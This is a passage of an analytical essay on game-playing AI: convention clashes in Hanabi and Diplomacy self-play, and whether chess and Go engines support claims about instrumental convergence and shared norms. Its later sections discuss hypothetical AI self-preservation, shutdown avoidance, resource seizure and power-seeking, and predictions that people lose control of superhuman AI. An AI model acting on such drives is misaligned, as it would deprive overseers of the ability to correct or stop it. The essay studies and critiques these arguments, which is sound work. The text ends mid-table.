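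Players could not settle how to play an opening 2-1 from experience, even though the roll comes up about once in 15 games, because the difference between the plays was so small. Sylvester's mistake was much larger, but it came in a complicated position that players might never see again.

Ease of calculation may matter too. The 15 rolls that hit a slot are easy to count, but how often the resulting back game leads to a win is much harder to work out, and early programs also got this wrong. The value of a donk bet is also hard to calculate because it depends on all the hands each player might hold and on the betting still to come.

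Poker also gives unusually poor feedback. A 2009 program called Hyperborean would have lost 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand to an ideal opponent, but it lost only 19 thousandths to Cepheus, which doesn't adapt to exploit weaknesses. Even after 100,000 hands, the margin of error is about 31 thousandths. Players can therefore keep a bad habit for years if nobody exploits it.

The hypothesis rests on only a few cases, which researchers probably reported because they were interesting. The first-round raise is a possible counterexample, since that decision comes up often but Cepheus departs sharply from how some strong players play it. Robertie's survey of sixteen experts would be a fairer test if it covers the other opening rolls, because the experts answered before strong programs existed. If the hypothesis is right, their mistakes should fall mostly on rolls where the best plays are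 nearly equal.

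## Hanabi and Diplomacy, where players must understand each other

In two-player chess, Go and poker, an equilibrium strategy is safe whichever equilibrium the opponent has learned. But when players must cooperate, two strategies that each work well among players who share them can fail when combined. Players then need a shared *convention*, such as driving on the left. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it lasts because others follow it.

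Researchers have used the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy to study whether self-taught programs develop the same conventions as each other and as people. Much of the evidence comes from *cross-play*, a test in which programs from separate training runs play together.

### Hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players, with 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

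- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points to all the matching cards in a partner's hand. This costs one of eight tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token.
- **Play a card.** If it doesn't fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all three are gone.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the number of every card it needs. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

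Suppose a player holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which the team has already played. If the partner points out both 1s, the player can't tell which one to play. If the partner points to the red 1 and names its colour, the hint itself tells the player only that the card is red. But the partner had little reason to use a hint on an unplayable card, so the player can safely guess that the card is playable. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners reason like this in their first game.

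Experienced players also agree in advance on what hints mean. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a popular convention called "good touch", which lets a player assume that every card a hint points to will eventually be playable. The rules don't guarantee this, so the convention works only if the partner follows it too.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much such inferences might help. For each card played in 425 online games between people, they calculated the probability that it would fail if the hints carried only their literal content. For example, a card with eight equally likely identities, three of them playable, would have a 5/8 chance of failing. The players' cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. They failed 5.3% of the time, whereas the safest card in the same hand, judged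 by the hints' literal content alone, would have failed 15.6% of the time.

The website's community publishes its conventions, and casual players probably rely on them less. Agreed codes don't account for the whole gap, because a partner who tends to point out playable cards would also produce one.

### Programs that understand only themselves

Bard and colleagues trained Hanabi programs by self-play, and their best two-player program from one learning method averaged 22.73 points with a copy of itself. They then took ten of the strongest runs of that method and paired them with one another. Each run scored at least 20 with its own copy, but the scores dropped sharply in cross-play, in some cases to almost zero. (A team that lost all its lives scored zero in this study, however many cards it had played.)

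The runs had developed different codes. One used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard their fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. Like people, these programs use hints to tell the partner what to do next, but they match hints to actions differently, and in Hanabi that difference is enough to lose the game.

How far separate runs diverge depends on the learning method as well as the game. A second method in the same study produced nearly the same strategy every time, mostly using number hints to show that the newest card was playable. Bard's team suspects this happened partly because the program remembered only the previous action, which left it fewer possible codes.

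Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an even larger gap with a stronger method called SAD. They trained twelve programs with each of four versions of SAD, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
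| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one pair of SAD programs, one program named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. The extra task of predicting whether each card was playable or safe to discard reduced such misunderstandings by encouraging programs to rely on the information they had about their cards.

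### How other-play works

Hu's team explains other-play with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever, and nine of the levers pay 1 point while the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play learns to choose one of the 1-point levers, because a program can always match itself. But two separately trained programs will choose the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

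Other-play makes a program learn this during training:

1. The designers list the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours.
2. At the start of each training game, the computer picks a random relabelling for each player. A hint that one player gives as "red" may reach the other as "blue", with the cards recoloured to match.
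3. The players try to get the highest score they can, as in ordinary self-play.
4. Training strengthens the choices that worked, and the next game uses new relabellings.

If *J* is the expected score of two players' strategies π¹ and π², ordinary self-play maximises *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play maximises

E[*J*(π¹, φ(π²))], averaged over all symmetries φ

A code in which red means "play the first card" and blue means "play the second" now fails, because the partner usually receives a different colour. A hint that identifies a playable card still works, since the card changes colour along with the hint.

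Other-play can still produce codes that treat all colours alike. One program trained with it used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that other-play can leave several incompatible solutions that are equally good by its own standard.

### Playing Hanabi with people

Hu's team asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with an other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play one, counting points from games in which they lost all their lives. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play program and 85% with the self-play one. On the same decks, the other-play program did better in 15 of 20 comparisons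 and worse in three.

The self-play program in this experiment had scored 20.99 in cross-play with runs that differed only in their random seed. It still did badly with people, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that they have learned human conventions. Other-play didn't fully reproduce those conventions either. Hu's team found its use of colour hints not typical of experienced players, but easy to understand.

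Later tests used larger samples but replaced the human players with programs that imitated them. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained "human proxies" on more than 100,000 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them by self-play while keeping them close to the human style. The table gives the average scores of other programs when they played with these proxies.

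| Partner | Score with human proxies |
|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 |
| Off-belief learning, no human games | 21.04 |
| Trained to play with an imitation of people | 19.41 |
| Other-play, no human games | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play, no human games | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, with a description of the conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without the description | 5.43 |

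Off-belief learning builds conventions in levels. At the first level, a program interprets its partner's earlier actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint has only its literal content. At each later level, it interprets them as if a program from the previous level had chosen them. A player reasons similarly about the red 1, starting from what the hint literally conveys and then asking why the partner gave it.

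The high score suggests that programs can rediscover some human Hanabi conventions without human games, if their training starts from literal meaning. Across the levels that Fukushima and colleagues tested, the gap between literal and actual failure rates grew from 1.6 percentage points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth, not far below the gap for people. But this measure doesn't show that the programs make the same inferences as people, and Dizdarević's team had not yet tested the proxies themselves in games with people.

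Fukushima's team also analysed about 2,000 older games between people and three hand-written programs. Judged only by the literal content of the hints, the cards people played had a similar chance of failing with all three programs, 38–41%. The cards actually failed 34.4% of the time with a program that ignored intentions when choosing hints, and 14.4% with the better of the two that considered them. People seem to have trusted all the hints to a similar degree, including those that implied nothing beyond their literal content.

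Language models are less likely than SAD to fail completely with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them, though not the newest models of 2026. The best averaged about 15 points, compared with more than 20 for human experts. When different models played together, their score fell between those that each achieved with copies of itself. Models can still misunderstand each other, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 did in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* when they made different assumptions about good touch.

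### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is a game of alliances for seven players competing for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18. On each turn, players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the designer made sure nobody could win without help.

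In the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, players can't exchange messages and can only signal their intentions through their moves. Support works only if it matches the other player's order exactly. If France supports a German attack on one province while Germany attacks another, the support is wasted. Either target might have been a good choice if both players had expected it.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against five leading players, including the top-ranked one. It averaged 87% of the available points, or 78% after a correction for luck. Alliances are impossible with only two players, so DORA did not need human conventions.

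The researchers trained DORA separately for the seven-player game. In a draw, a player with *C* centres gets a share of the points equal to *C*² divided by the sum of all players' squared centres. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. Playing alone against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, DORA scored 11.0%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA.

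### Keeping the program close to human play

The follow-up program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human moves. In self-play, each player then maximised

*u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ)

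where *u* is the expected game score, π is the player's strategy, τ is the imitation of people and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A large λ keeps play close to human habits, while a small one lets the player pursue a higher score. During training, players drew λ at random from a set of high and low values, so Diplodocus learned to expect partners who played more or less like people. In real games it used a low λ itself, which let it play better than the people it had learned to expect.

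The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played.

| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
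| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat an imitation of people | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is clearer, at 14 points with a standard error of about 5. DORA scored close to the 14.3% expected of an average player, which is far from superhuman. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all of them chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. Each also chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

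### Weak play or clashing conventions?

The self-taught programs may also have failed because they were undertrained or badly trained. A weak player does badly with any partner, even one who shares its conventions.

SAD's Hanabi scores count against this explanation. The programs averaged almost 24 out of 25 with their training partners, and other-play improved their cross-play without raising that average. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play programs for Yokai, another cooperative game, using 22 variations of the training code. To make sure the programs were competent, they tested only the 11 variations that played well enough. Programs trained with different code scored 4.85 together, almost the same as the 4.89 for programs that differed only in their seed, so small differences in the code caused no measurable extra misunderstanding.

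Even a strong program may play badly in situations that its usual partner never creates. When Bard's team paired a learned program with SmartBot, a hand-written one, SmartBot crashed because the learned program made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible. Low cross-play scores could partly reflect this fragility. Researchers could measure how much by translating one program's hints into the other's conventions and seeing how far the score recovers.

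But training settings matter. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) changed one ordinary self-play setting, the bonus a program gets for varying its choices. With a larger bonus than usual, separate Hanabi runs became almost perfectly compatible and did better in cross-play than programs from earlier specialised methods. With a smaller bonus, a program can more easily turn a small early preference into a fixed code, much as each AlphaZero run settled on one reply to the Ruy Lopez. Forkel's team also proves that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy.

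Incompatible codes are therefore avoidable in Hanabi, and some of the early failures came from the choice of settings. But longer training with the old settings would not necessarily have helped. In the lever game, even a perfectly trained self-play program picks one of nine equal levers. A larger bonus does not always work either. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree also made them play very badly.

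In Diplomacy, the best test of whether one program is simply stronger than another is to put each alone among six copies of the other. The stronger program should score above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, when it is alone, and the weaker one should score below that. In the 2021 study, SearchBot and the older program DipNet fit this pattern, but the pairs that include DORA do not.

| Programs A and B | A among six copies of B | B among six copies of A |
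|---|---|---|
| SearchBot and DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and a second DORA run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

Both DORA runs scored well below average as the newcomer, which a difference in strength can't explain. They had learned by the same method and differed only in their random seed, so they probably scored poorly because each had its own way of coordinating. The result for DORA and SearchBot also suggests this, but less strongly, because 11.0% is only about two standard errors below average.

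Another experiment in the same study offers some support for the undertraining explanation. A program trained from scratch scored 3.5% in games with six SearchBots. After brief further training with a better method for finding new moves, it scored 8.0%. Some of its trouble with human-like players therefore came from weak play, and the same may be true of DORA.

But more training made another program worse, one that had started from human games and then learned by self-play. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2022 that programs without the penalty for departing from human habits also became worse at predicting human moves as they trained. Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting those moves well.

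## What the games show about instrumental goals

An extra rook in chess is a more natural example of an instrumental goal than a hint in Hanabi. The rook helps whatever conventions the opponent follows, while the hint works only if the partner understands it as the player intended. Self-taught engines and people both learned to value extra pieces. But instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different final goals, and it is less obvious that chess provides such agents.

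### From a chess robot to a theorem

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully, because certain "drives" will appear in almost any sufficiently advanced system. A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), uses a chess-playing robot as its example. The robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. And it will protect its own goal, because a future version with a different goal would not play chess.

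*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) split the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents will still tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. The five Bostrom lists are survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Each has exceptions. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and an agent with equally powerful competitors may find further resources not worth the effort of acquiring. Bostrom also warns that we may be able to predict an agent's instrumental goals but not its particular actions.

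Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and its goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, with rewards multiplied by another factor of γ at each later step. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, and E is the average over possible goals. Roughly, power is how well an agent could expect to do from *s* if we didn't know its goal.

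The main theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes, such as final states that the agent never leaves. It applies when relabelling some states turns a smaller set into part of a larger one. For any goal, if its rewards are rearranged among the states in every possible way, the larger set is the better destination under at least as many of the resulting goals as the smaller set is. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so when the agent could end up in several other places, avoiding shutdown is better under most goals.

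The theorem assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. The two sets must also be separate from the agent's other long-run options. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, all weighted equally, although designers choose some goals far more often than others.

### One final state or three

A much smaller case illustrates the core of the theorem. An agent has two moves. The first leads to the final state A, and the second lets it choose among B, C and D. Since we don't know the agent's goal, we draw the values of the four states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so the second move gives access to the best state three times in four. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first move gives 0.5 on average and the second gives 0.75.

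This result assumes that the agent itself chooses among B, C and D. Games often give that choice to someone else.

| Who chooses among B, C and D | Probability that the second move is better |
|---|---|
| The agent | 75% |
| A partner with the same goal | 75% |
| Chance, with equal probabilities | 50% |
| An opponent with the opposite goal | 25% |

The 50% requires a symmetric distribution, such as an even spread. An opponent will pick the worst of the three, so the second move is better only if A is worse than all of them. This is why a chess player wants many options and wants the opponent to have few. In Hanabi, where the players share a score, it makes sense to use a turn to improve the partner's choices.

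The second move also loses its advantage if it has a large enough penalty. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.25 reduces its chance of being better from 75% to 50%.

### Predictable means, unpredictable moves

AlphaZero came to value material, mobility and king safety, as human teachers recommend, but its training runs split evenly between two replies to the Ruy Lopez. Someone who knew the rules and the aim of chess could have predicted that a strong player would protect its pieces and king, but not which reply it would choose.

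That is the pattern Bostrom described, and it is the best support from games for instrumental convergence. However, the researchers looked for these concepts because people had already written them into Stockfish, so the test wasn't blind.

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that he cannot predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker grandmaster but can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't know the city can't predict a friend's turns on the way to the airport but can predict that they will arrive. Elo ratings also predict results without using any information about moves. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

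The prediction that the stronger player will win can fail even in games. KataGo lost to Shin Jin-seo, who had a two-stone head start, and to a much weaker program that exploited KataGo's misjudgement of large rings of stones. Greater general strength makes a win likely only if the starting position is fair enough and the opponent cannot exploit such a weakness.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much broader prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people will, by default, lose control of a superhuman AI. The book also uses a chess engine to explain what it means for an AI to have goals. A passage that Lawfare quotes describes Stockfish defending its pieces and laying traps as if it wanted to win.

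The chess example supports only part of that broader prediction. As Yudkowsky explains, he could predict Kasparov's victory because he knew what Kasparov was trying to do. Nobody can predict in this way where an AI with unknown goals will steer events. Instrumental convergence is supposed to fill this gap by showing that most goals an AI might have would lead it to use the same means, so the chess example can't replace that argument.

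### The same goal on both sides

Engines and people may agree on the value of material simply because both are trying to win. To test instrumental convergence, researchers would have to change the player's final goal while keeping the game the same. Comparisons between AlphaZero and human players don't test it, because both have the same final goal.

The games show that some means to a goal don't depend on a human mind. Turner and colleagues wrote partly in response to critics who think that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating machines as people. AlphaZero learned the value of a rook without imitating people. But this only shows that a rook helps to win at chess, which the critics had no reason to doubt.

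Human players do have different final goals in one sense. A professional may want prize money and an amateur may want an enjoyable evening, but both try to win. Their different goals lead to the same means because people have chosen to reward winners with prizes and praise. If tournaments paid for something other than winning, professionals would play differently.

Comparing different games doesn't solve the problem either. Chess and Go differ in their means as well as their winning conditions. A stone in Go never moves, so the chess idea of mobility doesn't apply. A much broader description, such as "keep good options open", fits both games, but perhaps almost by definition. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* makes this criticism of some definitions of power. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, it is obviously useful whatever your ends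 are.

### Chess with a different aim

The rules of chess give some support to the idea that players with different goals would seek the same advantages. A player who is far ahead can usually win, but can also lose by resigning or offer a draw that the opponent will probably accept. A player who is far behind can count only on a loss. Being ahead therefore helps, or at least doesn't hurt, whichever of the three results a player wants.

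In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) turns this idea into a definition. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same probability distributions over outcomes and some additional ones. An agent with a random goal is then more likely to choose the situation that gives it more power. If the additional options extend the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that situation.

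Many real choices involve a trade-off, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will prefer. The proof uses two kinds of control over outcomes, which a chess player can picture as two ways to play the last round of a tournament:

- **Safe.** The player rules out one result, and the other two each have a probability of 1/2.
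- **Sharp.** The player picks one result, which then has a probability of 3/5, while the other two each have 1/5.

A player who needs only a draw should play safe, because safe play is certain to succeed and sharp play would succeed only 4/5 of the time. A player who must win should play sharp, because that raises the chance of a win from 1/2 to 3/5. Neither style gives more power in general, and two players in the same position can have good reason to play differently.

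In these examples, the players still prefer a win to a loss. Other forms of chess turn the aim around:

| Game | Aim | Extra pieces | The player's own king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | Checkmate the opponent | Help | Protect it |
| Selfmate, a type of chess problem | Force the opponent to give checkmate | Help | Expose it at the right moment |
| Losing chess | Lose all one's pieces | Mostly a burden | Give it away like any other piece |

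In a selfmate, White has to force Black to give checkmate. A lone king could never do this, so White needs strong pieces even though the aim is to be mated. Material is therefore useful for two opposite goals, giving mate and being mated. This is much closer to what instrumental convergence predicts than the agreement between AlphaZero and people is.

Losing chess makes captures compulsory, because otherwise players could refuse the pieces they were offered. This changes the value of mobility as well as material. The move 1.d3 gives White's bishop on c1 room to move, which is useful in ordinary chess. In losing chess, the bishop's long range becomes a liability, because Black can reply 1...g5 and the bishop has to take the pawn, which leaves it attacking another pawn on e7. A player still benefits from having good choices and forcing the opponent into bad ones.

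Material is therefore useful for several aims in chess, but not all of them. The value of king safety depends even more on the aim. These conclusions come from the rules, so they don't show what an engine would learn. Training AlphaZero from scratch on losing chess would test them directly. If researchers then predicted its evaluations from the same list of concepts, material should have a negative weight, at least late in the game.

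The published AlphaZero experiments changed the aim much less. One of the nine variants in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* counts stalemate as a win instead of a draw, but players still try to trap the enemy king. *Diversifying AI* gave AlphaZero players an extra reward for variety, which changed their opening moves, but they still played sound chess.

Turner and colleagues consider a more radical change in the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but replacing the usual score with arbitrary rewards. In their example, the player dies immediately by going left, but can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way. The best policy avoids going left for most sets of rewards, in the theorem's sense of "most". Few of these rewards resemble the original score, so the best policies for very different goals converge on avoiding immediate death. But this is a mathematical result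 about optimal play, and the researchers didn't train any agents.

### Nothing to gain beyond the board

Omohundro's robot can act in the world, whereas AlphaZero can only choose legal moves. AlphaZero can't copy itself, obtain more computers or stop someone from turning it off, so the fact that it has never done these things is no evidence against Omohundro's argument.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of positions it searches. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an ordinary chess engine to seize resources, but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose argument concerns systems that can model the effects of their actions on the world. The search space of a program that plans purchases or manages computers would include resources and shutdown.

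For the same reason, the value AlphaZero places on material is poor evidence that AI systems will accumulate resources in general. Money and energy serve many purposes, but a chess piece is useful only until the game ends. Bostrom describes an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. If using resources had no downside for the agent, it could keep using more of them to check that it had really made 32. AlphaZero has no reason to keep checking whether it has won, because the rules determine the result and end the game.

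King safety is also a poor model for self-preservation. Avoiding checkmate is part of what it means not to lose, so it belongs to the final goal. Checkmate doesn't harm the program, and the next game starts as usual. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation requires an agent whose goal extends into the future and that could help achieve it by continuing to exist.

### What random goals would favour

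Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. Gallow assumes that the value the agent gives to each possible world is independent of the others, with the same average and a symmetric spread. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring it more money or a longer life, because it is as likely to want to avoid these results as to want them.

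Gallow finds that agents making a sequence of choices are biased towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent will wait 90% of the time. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards keeping one's present desires.

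Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and argues that having more choices doesn't always make an agent safer. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. Getting resources can also waste time, as it would for an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

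Tarsney partly answers this. A living agent can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcome as if it were dead. An agent that survives therefore has the outcomes it would have had by dying, plus others. Information is similar, since an agent can ignore what it has learned and act as it would have before. In Russian roulette, neither option simply adds outcomes to the other, so the example doesn't contradict Tarsney's result.

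Much of their disagreement depends on whether an agent cares only about final outcomes or also about how they come about. Gallow's agent might see doing nothing as very different from being dead, even if the rest of the world turned out the same. Tarsney's main results leave out such preferences, though he suggests that an agent with unknown preferences is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. A person may refuse a dull or rude win, but AlphaZero gets the same reward for any win, so chess fits the simpler assumption that only outcomes matter. This makes games an unusually easy setting for instrumental convergence.

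Even agents that care only about outcomes don't always choose the option with more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of random goals. This can happen when the more powerful state is a detour. For example, it might lead to three destinations, while the other state leads more directly to two of them. An agent with even a slight preference for arriving sooner will then take the detour only if it wants the third destination most.

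Tarsney thinks that power is most useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. A chess player who is a queen ahead has nearly that much power over the result of the game. Diplomacy, where nobody can win alone, is more like a world of many rivals. A player may do better by looking weak and remaining a welcome ally, so a general tendency to seek power would predict less of the player's behaviour.

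Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, each member of a group would accept any pizza toppings another member suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Chess can't test this, because one player's win is always the other's loss.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

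AlphaZero provides little evidence about whether an agent will pass up a useful means for the sake of another goal, since winning is its only goal. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, is a better example because its penalty for departing from human habits could outweigh a gain in score. An agent can therefore pass up a useful means if its designers manage to give it a competing goal with enough weight.

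Thorstad also criticises the way Turner's theorem counts outcomes. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that an agent would go there under most goals, so designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If this seems absurd because Dreamland's states are all really alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would choose.

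The case with A, B, C and D has the same weakness. If we divide A into ten states with independent values, the first move becomes the better one 10 times out of 13. But if the ten states are only different names for the same thing, dividing A should change nothing. This problem doesn't arise in chess because the rules give every checkmate the same value, so a move that leads to one forced win is as good as a move that leads to a hundred. In the real world, no rule determines which differences between outcomes matter to an agent.

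Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own goal, so we can't predict its behavior from what it would do if its rewards were rearranged. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good goals but think it may be hard to specify goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorem can't settle this, because the answer depends on which goals training produces.

Games provide some evidence on that question. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The keys had begun as a means of opening chests, but the agent pursued them even when they no longer helped. This danger differs from the one Omohundro described because it comes from a mistake in learning rather than from good reasoning about how to reach a goal.

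AlphaZero misjudged the value of material early in training, but self-play corrected this because an opponent could punish the mistakes. By contrast, the key-collecting agent's training gave it no evidence that collecting spare keys was pointless.

Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less common as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. But KataGo had trouble with large rings of stones even when it played at a superhuman level, which is a reason for caution.

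## What the games show about norms

The claim about norms is that capable agents who have to deal with one another will rediscover human rules such as reciprocity, promise-keeping and respect for property, because these rules solve problems that any group of agents faces. This claim is separate from instrumental convergence because a kept promise, unlike an extra rook in chess, usually helps only if other people notice and respond with trust.

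### The case for shared norms

The best-known evidence comes from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

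Axelrod had the programs play each other over many rounds. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It won again against 62 entries whose authors knew the earlier result. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent within a match, but it won on total points because it drew so many opponents into cooperating.

People wrote all these programs, so the tournaments don't show that agents would discover reciprocity independently. Axelrod later evolved strategies from random starting points, and most came to resemble tit for tat, but they evolved against human-written programs. Which strategy wins also depends on which others enter. In an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Most then let a chosen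 few exploit them, and those few took the top places.

The essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* makes a more general case. It imagines asking members of every kind of successful civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, when each is trying to give the most common answer. Stealing here means taking resources from an agent capable of cooperation, without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument has three steps:

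1. A civilisation that condemns stealing is easy to imagine, because long-term plans need stable control of resources. One that openly praises stealing is hard to imagine, because its members would spend so much on guarding against each other.
2. Intelligent beings of many kinds could notice this difference.
3. Since everyone is trying to match everyone else, they will choose the answer with the simple, general argument behind it, which is that stealing is bad.

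The essay makes the same argument for trade that benefits both sides. It also argues that even civilisations that forbid stealing among themselves but allow it against outsiders could work out the common answer. But it distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing or following it. A civilisation could give the expected answer and keep robbing its neighbours, so the argument doesn't show that capable agents will respect property.

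In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive also gives a reason to follow the norm. If a group of AIs seized human property, each AI would have to wonder whether its own property would be seized next, and everyone would have less reason to work and invest. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could do better by earning money and buying paperclips than by risking a revolt.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an advanced AI might change its own goals to become better at cooperating, bargaining and making promises. This would work only if other agents could observe at least part of those goals. They argue that such AIs might end up with nearly the same goals in highly competitive environments.

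### Why chess and Go can't test the claim

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is a simple example. Players A and B each show one side of a coin, and A wins if the sides match. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
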